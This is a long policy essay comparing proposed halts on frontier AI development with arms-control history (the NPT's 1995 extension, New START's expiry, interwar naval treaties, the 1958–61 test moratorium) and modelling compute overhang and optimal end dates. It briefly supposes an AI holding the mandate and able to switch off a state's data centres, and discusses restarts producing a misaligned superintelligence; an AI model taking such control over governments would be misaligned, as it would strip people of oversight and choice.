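Under the NPT, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament talks in good faith. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for that commitment and for access to civilian nuclear technology. This unequal arrangement makes the NPT the arms treaty most like an AI mandate whose holder keeps the strongest systems for itself.

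Washington and Moscow originally proposed unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany, among others, did not want to renounce the bomb forever before they had seen how the treaty worked. Article X.2 was the compromise. Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force in 1970, its members would meet and choose by majority among three options:

- continue the treaty indefinitely
- extend it for one more fixed period, after which it would presumably end, since Article X.2 provides for no second extension conference
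- extend it for a series of fixed periods

The members could not let the treaty lapse in 1995. Instead of an expiry date, the drafters had set a date for a decision and restricted what the members could decide.

The conference to decide how long to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened in New York in April 1995. Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and several other non-nuclear states favoured rolling periods of 25 years. The nuclear powers had promised in 1968 to work towards disarmament but still had tens of thousands of warheads between them. States that could threaten to withhold the next renewal might get the nuclear powers to keep more of that promise, and indefinite extension would remove that leverage. Egypt and other Arab states also objected that a permanent treaty would bind them forever but not Israel, which had never joined and almost certainly had nuclear weapons.

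The United States, Russia and most of their allies wanted indefinite extension, and Canada gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for it among the treaty's fewer than 180 members. They could have won a vote, but outvoting several dozen states, each with a right to withdraw, would have weakened a permanent treaty. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, looked for a package that no state would insist on voting against. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own small nuclear arsenal, proposed much of the package.

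The package had three decisions and a resolution. The first decision strengthened the treaty's five-yearly review conferences by adding more preparatory meetings. The second set out principles and objectives, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by the end of 1996, early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The third extended the treaty indefinitely and recorded that a majority supported doing so. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution, which called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The delegates adopted all four texts on May 11 without a vote, though several states then recorded their objections.

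Indefinite extension was legally binding and took effect at once, but in return the nuclear powers mostly made political promises about later years.

### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Negotiations on a fissile material treaty have made little progress, and the planned Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction does not exist. Diplomats from non-nuclear states have complained ever since that they gave up their leverage in exchange for promises. Some of their governments went on to write the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which 95 states have signed, none of them nuclear-armed.

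The complaint is right about the promises, but it probably exaggerates the non-nuclear states' leverage. If the treaty had lapsed, many of them would have had to worry about a neighbour getting nuclear weapons long before the United States or Russia suffered much, so a threat to end it would not have been very persuasive. Under the rolling scheme that Indonesia and its partners proposed, each new period would have begun unless a majority of members voted to stop, so dissatisfied states would have had to persuade about half the world to end the treaty. Requiring a majority vote to *continue* would have given them more leverage and put the treaty at more risk.

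World nuclear stockpiles have fallen by more than half since 1995, but this doesn't settle the argument either, because most of the cuts resulted from the end of the Cold War and from deals between Washington and Moscow that didn't involve the non-nuclear states.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted well. Only North Korea has announced a withdrawal, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. The indefinite extension in 1995 may have helped by assuring each state that its neighbours' promises had no end date. But the treaty also survived its first 25 years with a decision on its duration still to come, so its survival since 1995 is only weak evidence for extending it indefinitely.

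The members' reviews of the NPT have gone much worse. At the eleventh Review Conference, held in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026, the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts and chose not to submit the last one for adoption.

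That modest text would have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both the Iran war and the five recognized nuclear powers' resistance to serious talk of disarmament. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, and Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* notes that this was the treaty's first run of three failures.

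The NPT remained in force after the May 2026 conference failed, because its continuation no longer depends on any conference. This is an advantage of unlimited duration. If extension had required consensus, a quarrel over a few sentences about Iran could have ended the treaty for about 190 states. But the nuclear powers faced almost no consequences for the failure. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes strong rhetorical support for the treaty but weak follow-through, roughly what advocates of rolling periods had feared.

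Restrained parties in an AI halt could face the same choice. They might accept an open-ended halt in return for a share of AI's benefits, or for the holder's promise to limit its own systems. They would then do better to insist that the holder deliver something before they give up their say over renewal.

### New START runs out of extensions

New START entered into force on February 5, 2011. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Its term was ten years, and the two governments could extend it only once, for up to five more.

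Its predecessor, START, had also expired on schedule, 14 months before New START entered into force. The gap caused little disruption. Both governments said they would act in the spirit of the old treaty, and they were close to finishing the new one.

The United States and Russia nearly missed the first deadline, in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts how President Trump offered a short extension late in 2020 if Russia would accept a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia refused. Joe Biden took office on January 20 and agreed to the full five-year extension two days before the deadline. The deadline forced a decision, but neither government used it to improve the treaty.

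In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine, but he did not withdraw from the treaty (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic. American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly for parts of 2024. By then most of the treaty's verification had ended, but its limits still applied. An AI halt could also break down in stages, and a company might lose confidence in its rivals' compliance years before the halt officially ended.

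By September 2025, New START's one extension was already in use, so only a new treaty or an informal promise could keep its limits in place after it expired. Putin offered to observe them for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, but the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without one. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two largest nuclear arsenals.

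Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover China as well as Russia's shorter-range weapons. On February 11, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States had shown no interest in keeping the limits while it sought something better, and that Russia saw no point in further offers. In October, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков: Россия не видит предпосылок для диалога с США по вооружениям* (2026).

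The mood improved somewhat in November, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

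The effects of the lapse may take years to appear. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many warheads as its missiles, submarines and bombers can carry, though it considers that very unlikely. Bombers would take days or weeks to load, but submarines would take many months. Congress prepared for the treaty's expiry in July 2025 by providing $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with it. The work was to begin after March 1, 2026.

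New START could have allowed repeated extensions, as START did. Allowing only one made the final date firmer, but it also meant that whether the limits continued depended on relations between Washington and Moscow in the winter the treaty expired. Nobody in 2010 could have known that Russia would be at war in Ukraine by then.

### Koremenos on why states choose limited terms

Koremenos, of the University of Michigan, has the best-known theory of why states limit the duration of agreements. When governments sign an agreement, they often don't know how its gains will be distributed later. A change in prices, technology or military power may turn a fair bargain into one that mostly benefits the other side. A limited term lets them renegotiate once they know more, so they aren't stuck with a bad bargain. But renegotiation takes considerable effort, so they won't want to repeat it too often.

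A simplified version of this argument, which is not Koremenos's own model, shows the trade-off. Suppose the yearly loss from an outdated bargain grows by *c* each year after a negotiation, and each renegotiation adds a one-time loss of *k*. With a term of *T* years, the average yearly loss is *cT*/2 + *k*/*T*, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/*c*). If *k* is 50 times *c*, the best term is ten years. If circumstances change four times as fast, so *c* quadruples, the best term falls to five years.

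For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. Roughly half had a limited duration. Her main finding on duration, which she also reported in a 2005 article, is that states are more likely to choose a limited term when they face this kind of uncertainty. This is a correlation, and it depends on researchers' judgments of how uncertain the parties were at the time. It is still useful evidence that governments use end dates to manage uncertainty, and that an end date needn't mean they expect the problem to be over by then.

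Koremenos used the NPT as an example in an earlier article. Italy and West Germany could not tell in 1968 whether the treaty would harm their nuclear industries or their security. They accepted a 25-year trial, and by 1995 they had learned enough to support making the treaty permanent. The theory explains their position better than that of Indonesia or Egypt, which already knew how the gains were distributed and objected mainly to that distribution.

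The United States and China would be very uncertain about how much each would gain from an AI halt between them. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt could favour the United States by preserving this lead or China by letting it catch up, so both governments might want to renegotiate within a few years.

But the cost of renegotiating, *k*, should include the risk that talks fail and the halt lapses while AI is still dangerous. If this makes *k* 100 times larger, the best duration under the simple formula becomes ten times longer. The theory therefore gives a good reason to renegotiate regularly, but a much weaker reason to let the halt expire if the governments can't reach a new agreement.

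### Parties that can leave and parties that can't

A government can usually withdraw from a treaty of unlimited duration, but a company under a domestic AI mandate can't leave by giving three months' notice. A mandate of unlimited duration is therefore much closer to permanent for the company, and an end date might be its only guaranteed exit.

A negotiated halt would probably involve both situations at once. The United States and China might agree to a treaty that either could leave, and then impose its limits on companies and researchers who could not opt out. Smaller countries might have little more choice, particularly if members could use force against outsiders, as in the MIRI draft. The experience of New START is therefore relevant to the two governments, but much less relevant to the companies, researchers and smaller countries.

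If an AI system held the mandate, a government's right to withdraw might have little practical effect. North Korea could leave the NPT because it controlled its own reactor. A state whose data centres the AI could switch off would need the AI's cooperation to resume development.

An AI halt would also be harder to continue informally after it expired. Lavrov could offer to match American restraint because each side can roughly monitor the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

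## What happens if a halt expires while the danger remains?

When New START expired in February 2026, Russia and the United States still had roughly the arsenals that the treaty had allowed them. The parties to an AI halt would probably be in a different position, because a ban on training frontier models doesn't stop people from making chips, inventing algorithms or collecting data. Developers could restart with far more of all three than they had when the halt began. If nobody had solved alignment by then, the new race might be faster and more dangerous than the one the halt interrupted.

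### What keeps growing

Chips are the most obvious case. Companies can keep building data centres to serve customers with permitted models, then switch the same machines to training when the halt ends. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better software, designing better chips, and producing more chips, each slower to take effect than the one before. A halt that restricts only training lets companies continue the slow work of making chips for years, and they can use those chips for the much faster software work as soon as the halt ends.

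Algorithms accumulate too, because researchers can work out better training methods on paper and in small permitted experiments. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that companies under Plan A would have to publish new algorithms, and governments would then decide which were too dangerous to use. This would gradually create a public list of banned methods that a developer could adopt almost at once if the deal failed.

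Permitted systems also generate data, such as records of user requests and tasks for training later models. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan thought that data might replace computing power as the main bottleneck by 2028 to 2030. If so, a halt that didn't restrict data collection would let developers stockpile the scarcest input. The project's model of AI progress leaves out data, so its estimates don't cover this possibility.

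Hidden projects affect who is ahead when the halt ends. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that about 1% of the computing power useful for AI progress lies outside large data centres. He thinks a secret project of that size would pose little threat within a couple of years but could achieve a great deal over decades. The longer a halt lasts, the harder it is for governments to know how far such a project has progressed. A government that suspects a rival of having a hidden lead will be tempted to restart at full speed.

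### Davidson's dry tinder

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to help study the fire. The tinder stands for computing power, which keeps growing after the plan begins to hold back software progress in about 2030. If the deal broke down, developers would have all the new chips and no restraint on using them.

Davidson's argument assumes that total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so by 2033 the explosion would be about 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there would have been four tenfold increases, making it about 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

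Most of the growth comes early. The AI Futures Project's figures, as Davidson reads them, have computing power growing about fivefold a year for the first four years and much more slowly after that. Applying his method to other years gives the following:

| Deal fails at the start of | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | A takeoff that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
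| 2031 | 5 times | 3 times | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25 times | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2035 | 1,000 times | 125 times | 3 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 600 times | 14 hours |

A halt shorter than a decade can therefore have this problem too. If chips accumulated at the same rate under Finke's five-year agreement, and the signatories let it lapse, the takeoff could be over in a few days.

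The last rows shouldn't be taken too literally, because they extend a rule of thumb far beyond anything researchers have observed, and some steps in research, such as waiting for an experiment's results, take time no matter how many chips are available. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a weaker relationship, in which quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, research would be 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040. A one-year takeoff would then last about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040, and most legislatures need longer than five weeks to pass a law.

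How much the speed-up matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a halt. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the halt could create the explosion its supporters feared. People who think the danger is real but moderate therefore have more reason to worry about compute overhang than those most frightened of AI.

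Davidson's second concern is the number of developers able to start an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, more companies and countries acquire the necessary chips and software during the 2030s. Each has to trust all the others to hold back, and each has a reason to go first if it expects another to do so. The overhang, which is dangerous if this restraint breaks down, can therefore help cause the breakdown.

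### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's answer is Plan A, which provides for destroying new data centres if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo says this is meant to return the world to roughly where it was before. Each country would be able to disable or destroy the other's new data centres. One suggestion is to build them in third countries, where destroying them would kill few people and be less likely to start a war.

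Davidson is most worried about whether any government would go through with destroying a cheating rival's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would protect the cheat, since a government that attacked would expect to lose its own data centres. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, because a country that kept them could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, these might make up most of the economy.

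Kokotajlo agreed that the costs would be huge and that governments might hold back. But he argued that they would do so only if they thought the rival's AI was probably safe, and that several years of slower, open research would make them better judges of that than they are now. His argument is fair as a comparison with having no deal, but less convincing as a prediction of how governments would behave. A president might also hold back under pressure from chip companies, or might need a week to decide, which would be a long delay if the takeoff lasts two weeks.

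The reply also covers only one way for a halt to end. If a halt expires on its agreed date, nobody has cheated, so nobody has grounds to destroy the data centres, and developers may use them as they like. A mandate with an end date would therefore need a separate rule about hardware built during its term, and companies would fight that rule harder than almost any other.

### Limiting the chips as well

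Davidson tentatively prefers to limit hardware from the start. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If this arrangement broke down, developers could start building again, but construction takes time, and they would have no large stock of unused hardware to switch on.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he favours Plan A's approach for several reasons. Governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. Existing safety methods are also more likely to fail on new designs than on larger versions of a familiar one. And with plentiful computing power, developers can use the safest known method even if it needs ten times as much computing power as the standard one.

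Davidson accepts that growing through hardware is probably safer while a deal holds, but argues that starting with few chips is much easier to reverse. Governments can add more chips later if they find that they can control them, but they will be very reluctant to tear down thousands of data centres once they have built them.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, including the machines used in its factories. The commenter guessed that rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed deal. Someone replied, conceding that this might be as good as Plan A but warning that hidden projects would matter more. By Davidson's arithmetic, a project with 1% of the world's chips should progress about 25 times more slowly than one with all of them.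 That handicap disappears if everyone else has given up their chips. The commenter thought that hidden chips would mostly wear out after about five years, which would help if the owner couldn't get replacements.

### Gan's clock

Davidson asks how bad the race would be if a halt failed, while Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how long a halt can last before cheating becomes too attractive.

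Gan's model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to absorb, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that has stopped. If the two countries agree to pause, neither becomes more capable, but computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more computing power with which to close the same gap.

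| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Minimum monitoring to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column shows the monthly rate at which inspectors would have to be able to find a violation. Gan derives it from the payoffs in an illustrative game. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%.

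If inspectors find violations at a rate of *m* per month and cheating takes *w* months, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence requires a probability of at least 32%, which means *mw* must be at least about 0.383, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, deterrence works only if cheating takes at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

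After that month, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them. Gan finds that a verified promise to match each other's safety research extends the limit to month 25.5, because it makes keeping the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while a one-month delay in responding to a violation brings it forward to month 14.8. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

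None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. But in the same simulation, when a follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The date of overtaking therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable.

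The direction of the result is more certain than the dates. As long as computing power grows and the gap in capability stays fixed, each month of compliance leaves less time to react if someone cheats. If computing power stopped growing, the time to react would stop shrinking, which is another argument for limiting chips.

Gan is much more optimistic than Davidson about the restart. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause of 12 months reduces this to 27%, and one of 24 months to 7%, even though computing power grows throughout and development resumes at a faster pace. The risk falls because safety research continues during the pause, and each year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

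This result depends heavily on the assumption that lessons from permitted systems carry over to much stronger ones. If they don't, a pause will improve safety less, but chips will still accumulate. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79% after a 24-month pause, compared with 99% for a race. Whether an expired halt leaves people better off than no halt therefore depends mainly on how much useful safety research they did during it.

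### How a scheduled restart can help

One clear advantage of a fixed date in Gan's model is that even a leader that never notices the cheating will stop waiting when the pause ends. The leader is exposed for either the time it needs to detect and answer a violation or the time left in the pause, whichever is shorter.

Suppose the follower starts to cheat in month 12 of a 24-month pause, and inspectors take ten months to find out. The follower catches up after 8.6 months of cheating, so the inspectors find out too late. If the pause had been due to end in month 18, the leader would have restarted after only six months of cheating, while it was still ahead. By the same figures, a pause of less than 12 months would keep the leader ahead even without inspectors. If the pause instead ends when a condition is met, nobody knows how much of it is left, so the leader has to rely on detection.

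This works only if the leader can resume promptly and then advance at least as fast as the follower's own research. It also doesn't protect the follower from a leader that cheats. Gan doesn't calculate what each side would gain or lose near the end of a pause, when the choice to comply may look different. Above all, the date protects a country from its rival but not from AI, because the leader restarts on time whether or not anyone has learned to do so safely. Relaxing the halt gradually could make the restart less abrupt.

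### Battleships after 1936

Battleship building resumed after the naval treaties between the world wars expired on a published date. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and, with a few exceptions, stopped them from starting new battleships for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended this ban to the end of 1936 for Britain, the United States and Japan. Those three countries laid down no battleships from 1923 to 1936. In 1937 and 1938, Britain laid down five, and the United States and Japan laid down two each. Britain started its first two on January 1, 1937, the day after the limits lapsed. The two Japanese ships, at about 64,000 tons each, were nearly twice the size the treaties had allowed.

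The Washington treaty's expiry does not seem to have caused the race. The treaty would have continued after 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934 after failing to win the right to a fleet as large as Britain's or America's. Its navy had asked for designs for the giant battleships two months earlier. By then Japan had also occupied Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. France, Italy and Germany had all begun new battleships before the end of 1936.

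The treaties' expiry was therefore more a result of rivalry than a cause of it. The treaties did affect when ships were built, however. Many British and American battleships dated from the First World War or earlier, and the building holiday had postponed their replacement. Some of the 1937 rush was a backlog that would have appeared even if Japan had been friendly.

The restart was also slow. Britain's first new battleship entered service in late 1940, America's in April 1941 and Japan's in December 1941. The treaties had limited the ships themselves, and the industries that supplied them had shrunk. Britain was so short of armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia. A limit on chip production would aim for a similarly slow restart. A halt on training alone would let chips keep accumulating, much as if the treaties had let navies build battleships and only asked them not to sail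 them.

### Nuclear tests after 1961

The moratorium on nuclear testing ended differently. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban, with no treaty or inspections in place. The United States had hurried through 37 tests in the seven weeks before it stopped.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
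| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The American commitment to halt nuclear testing expired at the end of 1959. President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. None of the countries in the moratorium did so, and the halt lasted another 20 months without a formal American promise, until Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended it at the end of August 1961. By then the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin, where the wall had gone up two weeks earlier. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had also tested several bombs.

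The testing race began in 1961, with no expiry to prompt it, rather than when the halt expired in 1959, which is fairly strong evidence that political relations can matter more than the date. But the case also shows that untested ideas can build up during a halt. Weapons designers had kept working, so both countries had nearly three years of ideas to test. The Soviet series began on September 1 and included the largest explosion ever set off, of about 50 megatons. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

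The analogy with nuclear testing fails in an important way, because restarting AI development could produce a misaligned superintelligence, which might leave governments unable to stop again. The return to nuclear testing spread a good deal of fallout, but after two years of heavy testing the three governments were still able to sign the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

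### Preparing before the date

Finke worries that developers who expect a halt to lapse will spend its last months getting ready. The naval case shows that preparation can begin much earlier and commit people to choices they later regret. Heavy guns took so long to make that Britain had to choose 14-inch guns for its new battleships before it knew whether Japan would accept that size as a limit. When Japan refused, Britain kept the 14-inch guns to avoid delay, while the United States, which had started later, switched to 16-inch ones. A laboratory racing to be ready for a fixed date might similarly commit itself to a training method before the safety research on it was finished.

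A surprise end to a halt can be worse for those who comply, though, because everyone can at least prepare for a known date. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that nuclear testing would resume that autumn. The Americans managed an underground test within two weeks of the Soviet resumption but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

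Much of this overhang might never exist, because companies may not buy hardware they expect to be barred from using. Gan assumes that computing power will keep growing but acknowledges that a pause could change investment. The decline of Britain's armour industry supports this view, since manufacturers had little reason to maintain capacity for ships that nobody could order.

But battleships have no civilian use, while chips that train frontier models can also run AI products for customers. Companies will keep buying chips during a halt if permitted AI is profitable, and Plan A expects permitted AI to transform the economy. The objection is stronger for equipment that is useful only for frontier training. If such equipment lasts about five years, buying it to use after a ten-year halt would make sense in the ninth year but not in the first. A fixed date would therefore probably reduce stockpiling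 at first and concentrate it near the end. The mandate's drafters could address this by including, from the start, a limit on deliveries in its last year or two.

### When the condition is wrongly met

A condition-based halt avoids a restart on an arbitrary day, but mistakenly finding that the condition has been met would release the same chips, algorithms and data. Kokotajlo says his team's main concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous. He considers this risk inherent in building superintelligence at all, and thinks anyone who is very afraid of it should support Plan S instead.

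An official but false finding that alignment is solved could be worse than an expiry in one respect. When a halt lapses on its date, everyone knows the danger may remain, and governments may keep inspectors in place or continue some limits informally, as the nuclear powers did in 1960. After such a finding, governments would have much less reason to do either. Companies would move faster because they believed it was safe, and the holder of the mandate would probably dismiss the people most likely to notice the mistake.

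## How could an end date be set when nobody knows how long alignment will take?

One way to balance ending a halt too early against ending it too late is to ask each year whether extending it for another year would do more good than harm. Economists call this a stopping problem. Another year gives researchers some chance of solving alignment, but it also delays AI's benefits, leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might have reduced, and adds another year in which the halt could collapse.

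### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the chance that alignment is still unsolved after *t* years is 10/(10 + *t*), which is 50% after ten years and 25% after 30. If alignment is still unsolved, the chance of solving it in the coming year is then about 1/(10 + *t*), which falls from roughly 10% at the start to 2.5% in year 30. Suppose also that ending the halt carries a 50% risk of catastrophe if alignment is unsolved and 10% if it is solved, and that each year of halt does as much harm as one percentage point of that risk. This leaves aside for now the chance that the halt collapses.

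Solving alignment is worth 40 percentage points, so extending the halt by another year is worthwhile as long as 0.4/(10 + *t*) exceeds 0.01, which it does until year 30. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the halt should end anyway and people should accept the 50% risk.

If the median stays at ten years but the yearly chance of success is constant, at about 7%, the benefit of another year is always about 0.4 × 0.07, or 2.8 percentage points, nearly three times the loss from waiting. In that case, the halt should continue until somebody solves the problem, and a backstop date could only do harm.

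With a constant 7% yearly chance of solving alignment, people know how hard the problem is and are waiting for a breakthrough, so a year of failure doesn't change their estimate. The falling curve describes people who don't know how hard it is, so each year without a solution makes them think it is harder. A distant end date makes sense only because they are unsure whether the yearly chance is above or below 2.5%. If they knew it exactly, they should wait as long as it takes if it was above 2.5% and not wait at all if it was below.

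The next table adds the risk of catastrophe when the halt ends to the expected loss from waiting, in percentage points. The halt ends early if researchers solve alignment before the set date.

| End date | Total cost, falling yearly chance | Total cost, constant 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Year 10 | 36.9 | 37.2 |
| Year 30 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Year 50 | 34.6 | 25.2 |
| Year 100 | 37.6 | 24.5 |
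| No date | No upper limit | 24.4 |

The exact end date matters fairly little if the halt can end early once alignment is solved. Under the falling curve, choosing year 50 instead of year 30, the best date, adds less than one point to the total loss, and choosing year 10 adds three. If the halt had to run its full term even after a solution, the best date would be year 10, with a total loss of 40 points.

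The yearly chance could also rise, for instance if better AI tools speed up safety research. Waiting could then be right even if this year's chance is too small to justify it, because the chance would be higher in later years.

### How much the inputs matter

Changing one input at a time moves the date a long way.

| Change to the falling-chance example | Waiting stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | Year 30 |
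| Median time to a solution is 30 years | Year 10 |
| Median time to a solution is 40 years or more | At once |
| A solution cuts the risk from 90% to 10% | Year 70 |
| Each year costs 2 points | Year 10 |
| Each year costs 0.1 points | Year 390 |

Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore set an earlier date, because waiting is less likely to help. But the belief that unaligned AI is very dangerous is a reason to set a later date, and many people who support a long halt hold both beliefs.

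The harm from a year's delay depends largely on whose lives count. About 62 million people die each year, roughly three-quarters of 1% of everyone alive. If aligned AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, treating a year's delay as equal to one percentage point of extinction risk is about right for someone who cares only about people living now and counts every death equally. Someone who also counts future generations will think extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, so for them one point is much too high.

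Waiting is less valuable if the judge can wrongly declare alignment solved. Suppose the chance of this is 3% each year. If alignment stays unsolved for ten years, the chance of a false declaration is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. Over 30 years it is about 60%. With a constant 7% chance each year of a real solution and no end date, about three in ten halts would end by mistake, and the total loss would rise from 24 points to 32.

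A backstop date limits how long a halt can last, but it doesn't stop a judge from going wrong early. A stricter judge makes fewer errors but takes longer to recognize a real solution. In the constant-chance example, cutting the error rate from 3% to 1% a year is worthwhile only if that delay is less than about five years.

### Bostrom's waiting times

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it were developed, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would increase life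 expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

People can also wait while safety improves. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if that is negative. This is the same as launching once the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever it was at the start. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch thresholds follow from its formula.

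| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
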